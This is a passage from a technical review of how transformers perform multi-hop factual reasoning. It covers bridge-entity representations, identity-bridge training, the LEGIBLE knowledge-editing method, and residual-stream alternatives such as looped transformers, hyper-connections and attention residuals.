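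Each extra layer doubles the distance, because every position works out its part of the chain at the same time. The general construction computes $k$ hops in

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, with one attention head per layer. A thousand hops take 11 layers.

Transformers can learn this solution through training. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on chains of up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, and the attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the construction.

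They also argue that no transformer of limited width can do much better. A network of computers, each with a small memory, can imitate any transformer with $L$ layers by exchanging messages in a number of rounds proportional to $L$. A widely used but unproven conjecture states that such a network needs on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$. If the conjecture is true, $k$ hops need on the order of $\log k$ layers. This result applies when $k$ grows as a power of the text length, no faster than its square root, and the stream's width times the number of heads grows more slowly than $k$. The width must be limited because the theory allows MLPs to compute any function, so a position wide enough to hold the whole text could do all the hops at once.

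The doubling trick doesn't carry over easily to facts stored in the weights. It works because every intermediate link has its own position in the prompt, where the model can prepare that link's pointer in advance. In the Machu Picchu question, "Peru" isn't in the prompt, so the model can't start looking up Peru's currency until the first lookup has finished. It could skip ahead only by storing combined facts, and the number of these grows quickly with the length of the chain. With 20 relations per entity, as in Wang and colleagues' data, each entity has 400 two-hop combinations and 160,000 four-hop ones. The model therefore usually has to do the lookups in a chain through unmentioned entities one after another, and each fact must be stored in a layer that comes after the previous lookup has finished.

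Writing out the intermediate results avoids this limit. Once the model has written "Peru", that token enters at the first layer, so every layer is available for the next lookup. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching if the only goal is the right answer. But it requires extra tokens. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer of limited width must write at least $k$ tokens to follow $k$ hops.

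## Training a model so that one step's output can be read by the next

A bridge entity can reach the right layer in time and still be useless because the second lookup can't use it in that form. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, suggest that training on single facts encourages this mismatch. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Neither example trains the model to make the vector that produces "Hay" resemble the vector that the birthplace lookup needs.

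They offer this as a speculative explanation for a failure in their experiments. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question. For the other 243, it contained only the two single facts. The models recalled these facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy was at chance when they had to answer directly. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, it was about the same for the correct city as for a random city from the test answers, so there was no sign of partial success.

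Storing the facts in the wrong layer order can't alone explain this failure. If the model stored facts at random depths, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts only into layers 0–12 and the second facts only into layers 12–24, but direct answers still failed.

They next added a loss at layer 10 that rewarded the model for representing the spouse at the end of "Russ's spouse". One version trained the stream so that the output matrix, applied there as in the logit lens, would predict the name. Another trained the stream to resemble the name's input embedding. Both losses became small on the training questions but not on new ones, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a correctly represented spouse would have been usable.

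The models did better when the second fact came from pretraining. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer when asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the real entity. Balesni and colleagues don't explain why facts from pretraining helped. One possibility is that pretraining had already connected "Scala" as a word to produce with "Scala" as a word to respond to.

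### Adding examples that map an entity to itself

If nothing in training connects the two roles, adding examples that connect them should help. Lin, Chen and Xu tested this in small transformers trained from scratch (*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, 2025). Their training data had facts of the form $(a, r_1) \to b$ and $(b, r_2) \to c$, but no two-hop questions. They then added examples, which they call identity bridges, that map the input $b$ to the output $b$.

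In a model trained without the identity examples, the researchers took the stream vector computed after $(a, r_1)$ and inserted it in place of $b$ in the prompt $(b, r_2)$. The model never produced $c$. Models trained with the examples answered nearly all the unseen two-hop questions in the simplest version of the task, where each subject has only one first relation. When the researchers kept the identity examples for only some of the entities, accuracy closely followed the share they kept.

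But the models may not have been doing two lookups. Lin and colleagues got the same result from a model that has no room for a second step. Its output scores are

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \Big(\sum_{t} E_{x_t}\Big) W_{\text{proj}}$$

where $E_{x_t}$ is the embedding of token $x_t$. Each token therefore adds a fixed set of scores to the possible answers, whatever else is in the prompt. Suppose "Machu Picchu" adds 2 to Peru and 1 to the sol, "country of" adds 1 to every country, and "currency of" adds 4 to every currency. The two-hop prompt then gives Peru 3, the yen 4 and the sol 5. The model gets the right answer without ever using Peru.

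"Machu Picchu" adds 1 to the score of the sol because of the identity examples. With them, "Peru" has to give high scores to both Peru and the sol, and "Machu Picchu" has to give a high score to Peru. Gradient descent favours weight matrices of low rank, which here means giving the two tokens similar scores, so "Machu Picchu" also scores the sol somewhat higher than other currencies. Without identity examples, "Peru" and "Machu Picchu" don't have to give a high score to any of the same outputs, and "Machu Picchu" scores all currencies about equally.

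The shortcut works less well when a subject has several first relations that lead to different answers, because the subject's fixed scores can't depend on which relation the question mentions. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues raised the number of first relations from one to nine, and it fell similarly in GPT-2 and in small models with the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma designs. This suggests that ordinary transformers used much the same shortcut. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights limited the decline. In models trained with either change, the stream after $(a, r_1)$ also came to resemble the stream for $b$, as a real second lookup would require.

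Lin and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The author's birthplace became a more likely completion, especially for questions the model had learned to answer. They interpreted this as evidence of a direct link from subject to answer, but a model that fills in the missing word "author" and then performs two lookups would produce the same result.

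### When the two representations become aligned

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove a similar result for a model with an attention layer. They treat a two-hop question as an analogy. If $a$ and $b$ both have the answer $b$, the model may represent them alike, and whatever else it learns about $b$ then applies to $a$ too.

The training prompts are the two-token sequences $(a_i, r_1)$, with the answer $b_i$; $(b_i, r_2)$, with the answer $c_i$; and the identity prompt $(b_i, r_3)$, with the answer $b_i$. The test prompt is $(a_i, r_2)$, with the answer $c_i$. According to the theorem, training with identity examples reaches a point where the loss is low and the model gets every test prompt right. Without them, the loss also becomes low, but the test error stays at chance level, $1 - 1/N$, throughout training, where $N$ is the number of chains.

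The difference lies in the cosine between $Va_i$ and $Vb_i$, where $V$ is the attention layer's value matrix. It approaches 1 with identity examples and 0 without them. A rough calculation shows why. Early in training, each example pushes the vector for its entity towards the output direction of the correct answer. In a wide model with random weights, the output directions $\beta$ for $b_i$ and $\gamma$ for $c_i$ are nearly perpendicular. Then $Va_i$ grows along $\beta$ and, without identity examples, $Vb_i$ grows along $\gamma$, so the cosine is about 0. If every second-hop example is accompanied by $\kappa$ identity examples, $Vb_i$ grows along $\kappa\beta + \gamma$ instead, and

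$$\cos(Va_i, Vb_i) \approx \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\kappa^2+1}}$$

For $\kappa = 3$ this gives 0.95. With that ratio, Xu and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.91 in the one-layer model and 0.96 in GPT-2.

The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The model has one attention layer followed by a linear layer. No later layer has to read what an earlier one wrote.
- All token embeddings start out perpendicular, so the model has no prior knowledge of which entities are similar.
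- The number of dimensions must grow faster than the square of the number of facts. This leaves out superposition and the interference it causes.
- Training updates the attention layer first and the linear layer afterwards, and the first-hop and identity examples must be sufficiently more frequent than the second-hop ones.

Another limitation is that the test prompt omits $r_1$. In the running example, the prompt is "Machu Picchu, currency" rather than "the currency of the country of Machu Picchu". Each subject also has only one bridge entity. The theorem is therefore about transferring a property from Peru to Machu Picchu, and it doesn't explain how a model picks out Peru when it has also learned who built the site.

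Some of the assumptions seem unnecessary in practice. GPT-2, with all layers trained together as usual, correctly answered 99.7% of the test prompts with identity examples and none without them.

The order of training may matter too. For analogies, Xu and colleagues prove that the model has to learn what two entities share before it learns the extra property of one of them. In GPT-2, reversing this order lowered success from 100% to 0.7%. The effect was weaker in pretrained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which got 33–53% of analogies right in the reverse order and 72–86% otherwise. If this carries over to two-hop questions, identity examples would come too late if the model had already learned both facts.

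### One entity reached through different facts

Models trained on some two-hop questions show better evidence of a second lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the set-up of the grokking experiments, in which the model sees 5% of the facts only on their own, never as part of a two-hop question. The model eventually learned to use such a fact as the first step of a new question, but never as the second.

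Zhang and colleagues took the layer-5 vector that holds the bridge entity and replaced it with one from a different fact that leads to the same entity. For example, they might replace the "Peru" vector computed from Machu Picchu with the one computed from Lima. Early in training, this replacement usually made the model answer incorrectly, but later the model usually still gave the right answer. Vectors from facts used in two-hop training became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer new combinations of those facts. Vectors from the isolated facts became interchangeable later, as the model became able to use those facts as a first step. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the information in the vector.

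Zhang and colleagues conclude that composition improves because the representations of the same entity align. But the curves match partly because of how the test is designed. Inserting the "Peru" vector that the model computes from "Lima" into a currency question is almost the same as asking for the currency of Lima's country, so the patch should succeed whenever the model can answer that question. The patch does establish that the answer passes through this one vector, which rules out the direct shortcut.

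Their explanation for the isolated facts is that the upper layers are never trained to do the second lookup. On a single fact such as "Peru, currency", the lower layers already find the sol, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. Consistent with this, a linear map predicted the final vector almost perfectly from layer 5 onward for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

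They then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, giving them the hidden vectors for the entity and the relation instead of the tokens. This greatly improved accuracy on two-hop questions that use those facts in the second step, even though the training included no two-hop examples. The result doesn't show whether the upper layers had stored the facts in an unusable form or not at all, because training on the facts in the form those layers will receive would fix either problem.

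### Finding where the second lookup reads

A more direct solution is possible in models with a large store of knowledge, because they already have a usable representation of the bridge entity. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) presents LEGIBLE, a method that trains a model on new facts so that they produce that representation. The single-author preprint tests the method on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

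Suppose we want a model to treat the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya as a citizen of Latvia, and then to give the official language of her country. The bridge is the last token of the description "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". Shi's procedure for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, is:

1. **Find where reading starts.** On questions outside the test set, replace the stream vector at the bridge with the vector the model computes for the correct entity in the sentence "This is about Latvia". Try each layer in turn. Replacements in layers 2–10 raised accuracy from 0.06 to as much as 0.20, while naming the entity in the question gave 0.34. Later replacements had little effect.
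2. **Find where reading ends.** Stop all later tokens from attending to the bridge from some layer onward. Choose the earliest layer at which at least 90% of the previously correct answers survive. This was layer 24.
3. **Record the target.** Run the original model on "This is about Latvia" and store the vector at "Latvia" in layer 24.
4. **Train the fact.** Use the ordinary language-modelling loss on the fact and its paraphrases, plus a loss that pulls the bridge towards the target.

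If $v$ is the edited model's vector at the bridge and $v^{*}$ is the stored target, both at layer 24, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|v - v^{*}\|^2}{\|v^{*}\|^2}$$

A similar term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$, holds the bridges of three other people's countries where they were before the edit. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}})$$

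with $w = 3$. The model generates the descriptions itself, and training uses no two-hop questions. An edit takes about 11 seconds when eight run together on one large graphics processor.

The target should be at the end of the reading range because the bridge drifts in later layers. When Shi applied the loss at layer 10, the bridge had moved back to a distance of 0.56 from the new entity by layer 24, and accuracy was lower. The description also has to end in a noun phrase. Early versions that ended in a verb, such as "the continent where Peru is located", taught the model to answer "located".

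Step 2 also limits how much this account can explain. Even when Shi blocked attention to the bridge from the early layers onward, more than half of the model's correct answers stayed correct. Those answers must have come from a shortcut or from information stored at other tokens.

### Results on edited facts

The main test has 213 questions that combine a first fact changed by training with a second fact learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of them correctly after plain fine-tuning and 71% after LEGIBLE. The unedited model scored 54% on the same chains with their original facts. The median distance between the bridge and the new entity at layer 24 was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.16 after LEGIBLE.

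LEGIBLE trains the model to reduce the distance, so the fall isn't evidence by itself. Shi's patching experiments are better evidence. In models edited by other methods, replacing only the bridge vector with the original model's vector for the new entity raised accuracy from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 0.20. So the second lookup worked in these fine-tuned models but lacked a usable input. Putting the old entity's vector back into models edited with LEGIBLE lowered accuracy from just over 0.5 to between 0.12 and 0.31, depending on the model.

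The mistakes also look like an output–input mismatch. Models edited with plain fine-tuning or CaKE gave the bridge entity as the answer in 25–56% of their errors. For example, the fine-tuned model answered "Latvia" when asked for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country.

Shi compared LEGIBLE with several other ways of writing a fact into a model. CaKE, an editing method from Yao and colleagues, adds practice tasks that use the new fact, for instance by temporarily calling Japan "green" and asking for the capital of the green country. The two lens losses come from Balesni and colleagues. Self-distillation has the model write two-hop questions and answer them with the new fact in its prompt, then trains it on those questions and answers. BRACE describes the bridge entity with the same phrases in all its training sentences. LRSD pulls the subject's middle-layer vectors towards its late-layer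 vectors. AlphaEdit changes early MLP layers where they process the subject's name.

| Method | Two-hop accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Similar facts kept, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, model's own facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Input-embedding loss | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
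| Logit-lens loss | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Self-distillation | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| BRACE | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| LRSD | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

(The last column is the share of facts about other subjects, with the same relation, that the model still answers correctly after the edit.)

In Shi's tests, CaKE improved the overall score but not the score on questions that continue from the newly written entity to another fact. This is surprising because Yao and colleagues report that CaKE raised multi-hop accuracy on Llama 3 8B to 57.3%, from 27.6% with plain fine-tuning. However, the two studies count different questions. In 241 of the 300 standard test cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, the answer is the new entity itself, so the model only has to produce the word it was trained to produce.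 Plain fine-tuning already gets 81–89% of such questions right.

Facts edited with AlphaEdit work nearly as well as the model's own facts, even though AlphaEdit doesn't target the bridge. It also damages far fewer similar facts than LEGIBLE, which damages about a third of them. But AlphaEdit's edits depend on the prompt naming the subject. When the edited fact was the second step, so that its subject was never named, the model answered only 6–12% of questions correctly with AlphaEdit, compared with 73–94% with LEGIBLE.

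The scoring is generous, since an answer counts if the correct name appears anywhere in the output on either of two wordings of the question. Under a stricter rule that also rejects outputs naming the bridge or the old answer, accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.50 for LEGIBLE, 0.15 for plain fine-tuning and 0.35 for the model's own facts. The order is the same, so loose scoring doesn't explain the gain. Repeated wording doesn't explain it either, because accuracy was 0.69 on questions that didn't contain a description used in training.

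LEGIBLE also raised accuracy on the benchmark where Balesni and colleagues had found about 20% accuracy. Llama-3-8B answered 0.17 of the questions correctly after plain fine-tuning, at most 0.22 with either lens loss, and 0.49 with LEGIBLE. Accuracy was 0.67 when the question named the real entity. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.38 on the main test with plain fine-tuning and 0.78 with LEGIBLE.

### Which part of the target matters

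Shi also kept the loss, layer and weight fixed and changed only the target. Pulling the bridge towards the new entity's output direction gave an accuracy of 0.22–0.23 across the three models, and pulling it towards the entity's input embedding gave 0.25–0.27, both slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. These results cannot be attributed to the distinction between a word to output and an entity to look up alone, because the loss applies to the whole vector. Pulling a layer-24 vector towards a single output direction also removes everything else in it that the later layers use.

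Shi also tested a target vector taken from the end of a prompt that makes the model repeat the entity's name. The model is about to output the name at that point, yet this target gave 0.67 on Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.50 on the other two models. A vector can therefore both signal the output word and be readable by the second lookup. Plain fine-tuning leaves out the part that the second lookup reads, and a stronger signal for the output word doesn't supply it.

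### Facts learned in ordinary pretraining

Shi argues that pretrained facts have the same problem. For 1,302 books and other works whose authors Qwen2.5-7B can name, the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens 78% of the time at the end of "was written by". At the bridge in "The person who wrote this work died in", it ranked the author that high at most 0.1% of the time in any layer from 8 to 26. But the logit lens could miss an author encoded in the form the second lookup needs.

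Intervening on the model gives clearer evidence. Replacing the bridge vector at layer 8 with the model's own vector for the author raised two-hop accuracy from 0.27 to 0.39. Using LEGIBLE to rewrite facts the model already had, which adds no information, raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.89 on questions whose second relation and wording were not in the training data. Plain fine-tuning on the same facts lowered it to 0.57. So the way the model encodes the bridge does limit its accuracy on some questions about pretrained facts, at least in this one model.

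But the mismatch can't be complete. The unedited models in the table answered about half of their two-hop questions, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same word directions worked both for entities the user typed and for entities the model had inferred. Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining provides a form of identity bridge, because ordinary text gives models so much practice copying and restating words. Nobody has tested this by removing text that gives such practice from a large model's training data.

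Repairing a pretrained model this way would also take a lot of work, because the repair doesn't spread from one fact to another. Shi rewrote 120 facts that shared a relation, and two-hop accuracy on the relation's other facts rose only from 0.54 to 0.56. A linear map that converted bridge vectors into the readable form for half of the authors didn't help with the other half.

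## Architectures that reuse layers or replace the single stream

A different architecture might avoid the slow work of rewriting facts one at a time. Some designs run the same layers several times, so a result computed late in one pass can reach the layers that use it in the next. Others replace the single residual stream, so a component may miss a signal even if it reads along exactly the right direction. The five questions about a computation still apply to these models, but the calculations used to answer them change.

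### The same layers on every pass

A looped transformer runs the stream through the same block of layers repeatedly, usually a fixed number of times, with each pass starting from the previous pass's output. In the earlier example, a 12-layer model looks up currencies in layers 6 to 9, but "Peru" first appears in layer 11. If the model runs all 12 layers twice, the second pass can look up the currency.

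Shared weights make connections easier to list. Component $i$ writes along $w_i$ and component $j$ reads along $r_j$ on every pass, so the virtual weight $r_j \cdot w_i$ is the same between any two passes. In a loop, a component can reach every component of the block on the next pass, including itself, whereas in a plain stack it can reach only later layers.

Ablation needs more care when layers are reused, because deleting a component's weights removes it from every pass. To find the pass on which a component's output matters, we have to change that output on one pass at a time. The effects of deletion also compound from pass to pass, as they do when many layers each remove a little of a signal.

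Looping doesn't by itself let the second lookup read the first one's result. Suppose the typed word "Peru" enters the stream along $(1,0)$, and the currency lookup reads along $(1,0)$. If the lookup for Machu Picchu writes "Peru" along $(0,1)$, the currency lookup receives 1 from the typed word and 0 from the inferred one, however many passes the model makes. Training can fix this by turning the write direction, or by moving the read direction to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which picks up 0.71 of either version. But training on single facts alone doesn't favor either change. In the grokking study, sharing weights between the two halves of the model helped it combine facts it had seen only individually, but the training data also contained many two-hop questions about other facts, which could have taught it a common encoding.

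### What looping improves

*From Growing to Looping* compares looped models with ordinary ones trained on the same data, about 400 billion tokens for the larger size. It also includes a depth-grown model, LIDAS, which starts shallow and gains layers during training by copying its middle layers. The copies can then change independently, so LIDAS ends up with 24 different layers.

| Model | Different layers | Layers run | Simple reasoning tests | Questions from memory |
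|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 34.6 | 18.6 |
| LIDAS | 24 | 24 | 48.0 | 19.1 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 35.4 | 17.3 |
| 12 layers run twice | 12 | 24 | 41.2 | 15.3 |
| 4 layers, then 4 run four times, then 4 more | 12 | 24 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 16.6 | 10.4 |
| 4 layers run six times | 4 | 24 | 33.8 | 15.1 |

In the reasoning tests, a model has to copy words or follow assignments, such as finding c given a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b. Running 12 layers twice improved the reasoning score by 5.8 points over running them once, but lowered the scores on questions answered from memory and on mathematical word problems (3.3 compared with 5.4). LIDAS did best on the reasoning tests without sharing any weights, so the gain doesn't require exactly shared read and write directions.

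These tests also put every link of the chain in the prompt. They therefore show that these architectures are better at following chains like those in Sanford and colleagues' pointer task, but provide little evidence about whether they are better at recalling Peru from memory and then using it to recall the sol.

The internal measurements suggest that looped models use their later passes. On a variable-assignment task, a tuned lens could read the ordinary model's final answer at a relatively early layer, while the predictions of the looped models and LIDAS kept improving until later. Their streams also grew more slowly than the ordinary model's, which should reduce dilution. The researchers also removed one layer's output from the input of one later layer at a time. In LIDAS and the model that loops only its middle layers, one layer in every four depended strongly on many earlier ones.

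Looping the whole stack made the model fragile. Swapping a single middle layer did much more damage to the model that ran 4 layers six times than to the other models. Keeping separate layers at the beginning and end restored robustness.

Running a looped model for more passes than it was trained for usually doesn't help. *From Growing to Looping* found no benefit from further passes on its simplest variable-assignment test, and cites earlier work in which extra passes often made looped models worse. We would expect extra passes to extend the chain of lookups if each pass performed one lookup and wrote its result in the form the next pass reads. Since they usually don't help, the trained number of passes may be part of the algorithm, with the last pass preparing an output rather than another input.

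### Several streams with learned mixing

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, carry $n$ vectors at each token position instead of one. If $X_\ell$ is a matrix with one stream per row and $f_\ell$ is an attention or MLP part, the update is

$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell + (H^{\text{post}}_\ell)^\top f_\ell\big(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell\big)$$

The row of weights $H^{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input of d_model numbers, and $H^{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output across the streams. The $n \times n$ matrix $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams as they bypass the layer. All three have a fixed part and a part that the model computes from the current streams. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual stream.

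Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found in *mHC* that mixing accounted for most of the benefit, 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss. But in a 27-billion-parameter model, the product of the mixing matrices across layers could amplify a signal about 3,000 times, which made training unstable.

The manifold-constrained version therefore requires every entry of $H^{\text{res}}$ to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. The product of any number of such matrices has the same property, so mixing can't amplify a signal. The model approximately meets this requirement by exponentiating the entries and then repeatedly dividing columns and rows by their sums. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that a finite number of repetitions doesn't guarantee an exact result.

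The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two released models that use the constrained version, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Both models repeat the normalisation 20 times. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that Tencent's Hy4-preview uses four streams with $H^{\text{res}}$ fixed at the identity, and that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a related design with four gated branches.

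### A virtual weight with a routing factor

To find the virtual weight between a component in part $i$ and one in part $j$, we follow the write through the update rule. It enters the streams with weights $H^{\text{post}}_i$, passes through every mixing matrix in between, and reaches the reader with weights $H^{\text{pre}}_j$. The result is

$$g_{i\to j}\,(r\cdot w), \qquad g_{i\to j} = H^{\text{pre}}_j\, H^{\text{res}}_{j-1}\cdots H^{\text{res}}_{i+1}\,(H^{\text{post}}_i)^\top$$

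Mixing combines whole streams without rotating the directions within them. The new virtual weight is therefore the old one multiplied by a single number $g$, which is the same for all pairs of components in those two parts.

Take two streams, a writer that uses only the first, and two mixing matrices in between that each exchange 10%:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.18\\0.18&0.82\end{pmatrix}$$

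A reader of the first stream has $g = 0.82$, and a reader of the second has $g = 0.18$. If $r \cdot w = 0.71$, as in the four-dimensional example, the two virtual weights are 0.58 and 0.13. Without mixing, the second reader would receive nothing, even though its read direction has the same dot product with $w$.

Composition scores still rank the pairs between two given parts correctly, because $g$ scales them all equally. But comparisons across layers must also include $g$, and a high score no longer shows that the signal can get through. In the constrained version, $g$ can't be negative, so it can't turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one. The original version doesn't guarantee this because it allows negative weights.

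Because $g$ varies with the input, we must record the routing weights on the prompt we are studying. For path patching, we add $g(o'-o)$ to the reader's normal input and hold the routing fixed. Recomputing the routing would also change how strongly the reader receives every other signal.

### How a large model uses its four streams

Zhao and colleagues measured the routing in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, which has 43 layers. A typical attention or MLP part reads from about two of the four streams and writes to slightly fewer. Streams 0 and 1 are the main source for 32 of the 44 parts in layers 0–21, while streams 2 and 3 are the main source for 36 of the 42 parts in the later layers. A signal that an early layer writes only to stream 0 may therefore be hard for most late layers to read.

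They then changed the routing without retraining:

| Change | Rise in perplexity | Change in average of six benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the three most heavily weighted streams only | 2.4% | −0.4 |
| Read from the top two only | 12.1% | −2.9 |
| Write to the top three only | 2.7% | −0.1 |
| Write to the top two only | 14.0% | −6.6 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% | – |
| Mixing in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 0.2% | −0.3 |
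| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% | 0.0 |

These results make the virtual weights much easier to estimate, because we can ignore mixing in the second half of the model and use average mixing matrices in the first half. The read and write weights still vary with the token, but in a typical text about nine tokens in ten share the same main stream at a given part. An average $g$ is therefore a sensible first estimate, which we can then check on individual prompts.

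Writing to only two streams lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 95.8% to 58.2%, but didn't change accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU. GSM8K can't show whether the drop occurred because multi-step computation needs the extra streams or because small errors built up from token to token in the long solutions the test requires.

### Smaller models behave differently

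In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied much smaller models and found that layers mainly read from and wrote to a single dominant stream, whose vectors became much longer than those of the other streams. They also trained crosscoders across the four streams and assigned each feature to the stream where its direction was longest. From layer 4 onward, most features were assigned to the dominant stream. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a stream with longer vectors needs longer feature directions even if every stream carries the same features.

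Both studies found little mixing between streams in later layers. Alimaskina and colleagues interpret this as unused capacity, but some of the low mixing may be useful, because streams can carry separate signals over many layers only if they mix very little. If two streams exchange 10% at every step, the difference between them shrinks to about 1% of its original size after 20 steps. Layers can still move information between streams by reading from one and writing to another. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 38% of the attention and MLP parts read mainly from one stream and write mainly to a different one.

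One stream may come to dominate partly because all streams start as exact copies. When Alimaskina and colleagues gave each copy its own learned scaling, the norms became more even and perplexity fell in 15 of 16 comparisons, in the best case from 55.4 to 49.1.

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested how a model with 781 million parameters causally uses its four streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. With streams 0 and 2, restoring either one repaired 75–81% of the damage, so each can largely replace the other. Streams 1 and 3 also had similar representations, but restoring stream 3 repaired 82%, while restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%.

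The model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, too few to test factual recall, so Peng and colleagues measured changes in the whole output distribution instead. Zeroing a whole stream removes thousands of signals at once. The experiment can therefore show that two streams are interchangeable overall, but a particular bridge entity could still be in only one of them.

### Choosing which earlier outputs to read

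Attention residuals, a design from the Kimi team, have no running sum. Each attention or MLP part computes its own weighted average of all earlier outputs. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the rule, which in our notation is

$$h_\ell = \sum_{k<\ell} \pi_{k\to\ell}\, v_k, \qquad \pi_{k\to\ell} = \frac{\exp\big(q_\ell\cdot\text{norm}(v_k)\big)}{\sum_{u<\ell}\exp\big(q_\ell\cdot\text{norm}(v_u)\big)}$$

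Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_k$ is the output of part $k$, and $q_\ell$ is a learned vector that belongs to the reading part. The weights $\pi$ depend on the token and sum to 1.

This can nearly eliminate dilution. Suppose a part reads 40 earlier outputs, each of length 1 and in unrelated directions. In an ordinary stream, each output is 0.16 times as long as their sum. If the part instead gives one output a weight of 0.5 and divides the remaining 0.5 evenly among the other 39, the weighted output is 0.99 times as long as the part's whole input.

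In an ordinary stream, a component can delete a signal for all later readers by writing its negative. Here, a reader that gives the original output a weight of 0.3 and its negative a weight of 0.1 still receives 0.2 of the signal. We therefore have to measure how much of a signal remains in each reader's input separately.

If we hold the depth weights fixed, the virtual weight is $\pi_{k\to\ell}\,(r\cdot w)$. But the output $v_k$ helps to set its own weight. Let $a$ be the activity of a component that writes $a\,w$ into $v_k$, and let $s_k = q_\ell\cdot\text{norm}(v_k)$. Differentiating the reading gives

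$$\frac{\partial (r\cdot h_\ell)}{\partial a} = \pi_{k\to\ell}\Big[r\cdot w + r\cdot(v_k-h_\ell)\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a}\Big]$$

Because of the second term, a component can affect a reader even if $r\cdot w = 0$. If its write raises the weight of $v_k$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the reader receives twice as much of everything else in that output. To tell the two effects apart, we patch once with the depth weights frozen and once with them free to change. These conclusions follow from the update rule, but all the studies of stream use described above concern hyper-connections, so they can't show how large the second effect is in trained models.

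Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory. The block version therefore adds together the outputs of several consecutive parts. It stores one sum for each finished block (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026), and later layers choose among these sums. A later layer gives every output in a sum the same weight, so deletion within a block works as it does in an ordinary stream.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model that uses this version, with each block covering four ordinary layers. In trials on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the change lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.9 points.

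### Different depth weights for different coordinates

*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) divides the d_model coordinates into $H$ groups and gives each group its own depth weights. In models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.06 to 0.15 compared with an ordinary transformer, and four or eight groups worked best.

With the depth weights held fixed, the virtual weight becomes a sum over groups:

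$$\sum_{m=1}^{H} \pi^{(m)}_{k\to\ell}\,\big(r^{(m)}\cdot w^{(m)}\big)$$

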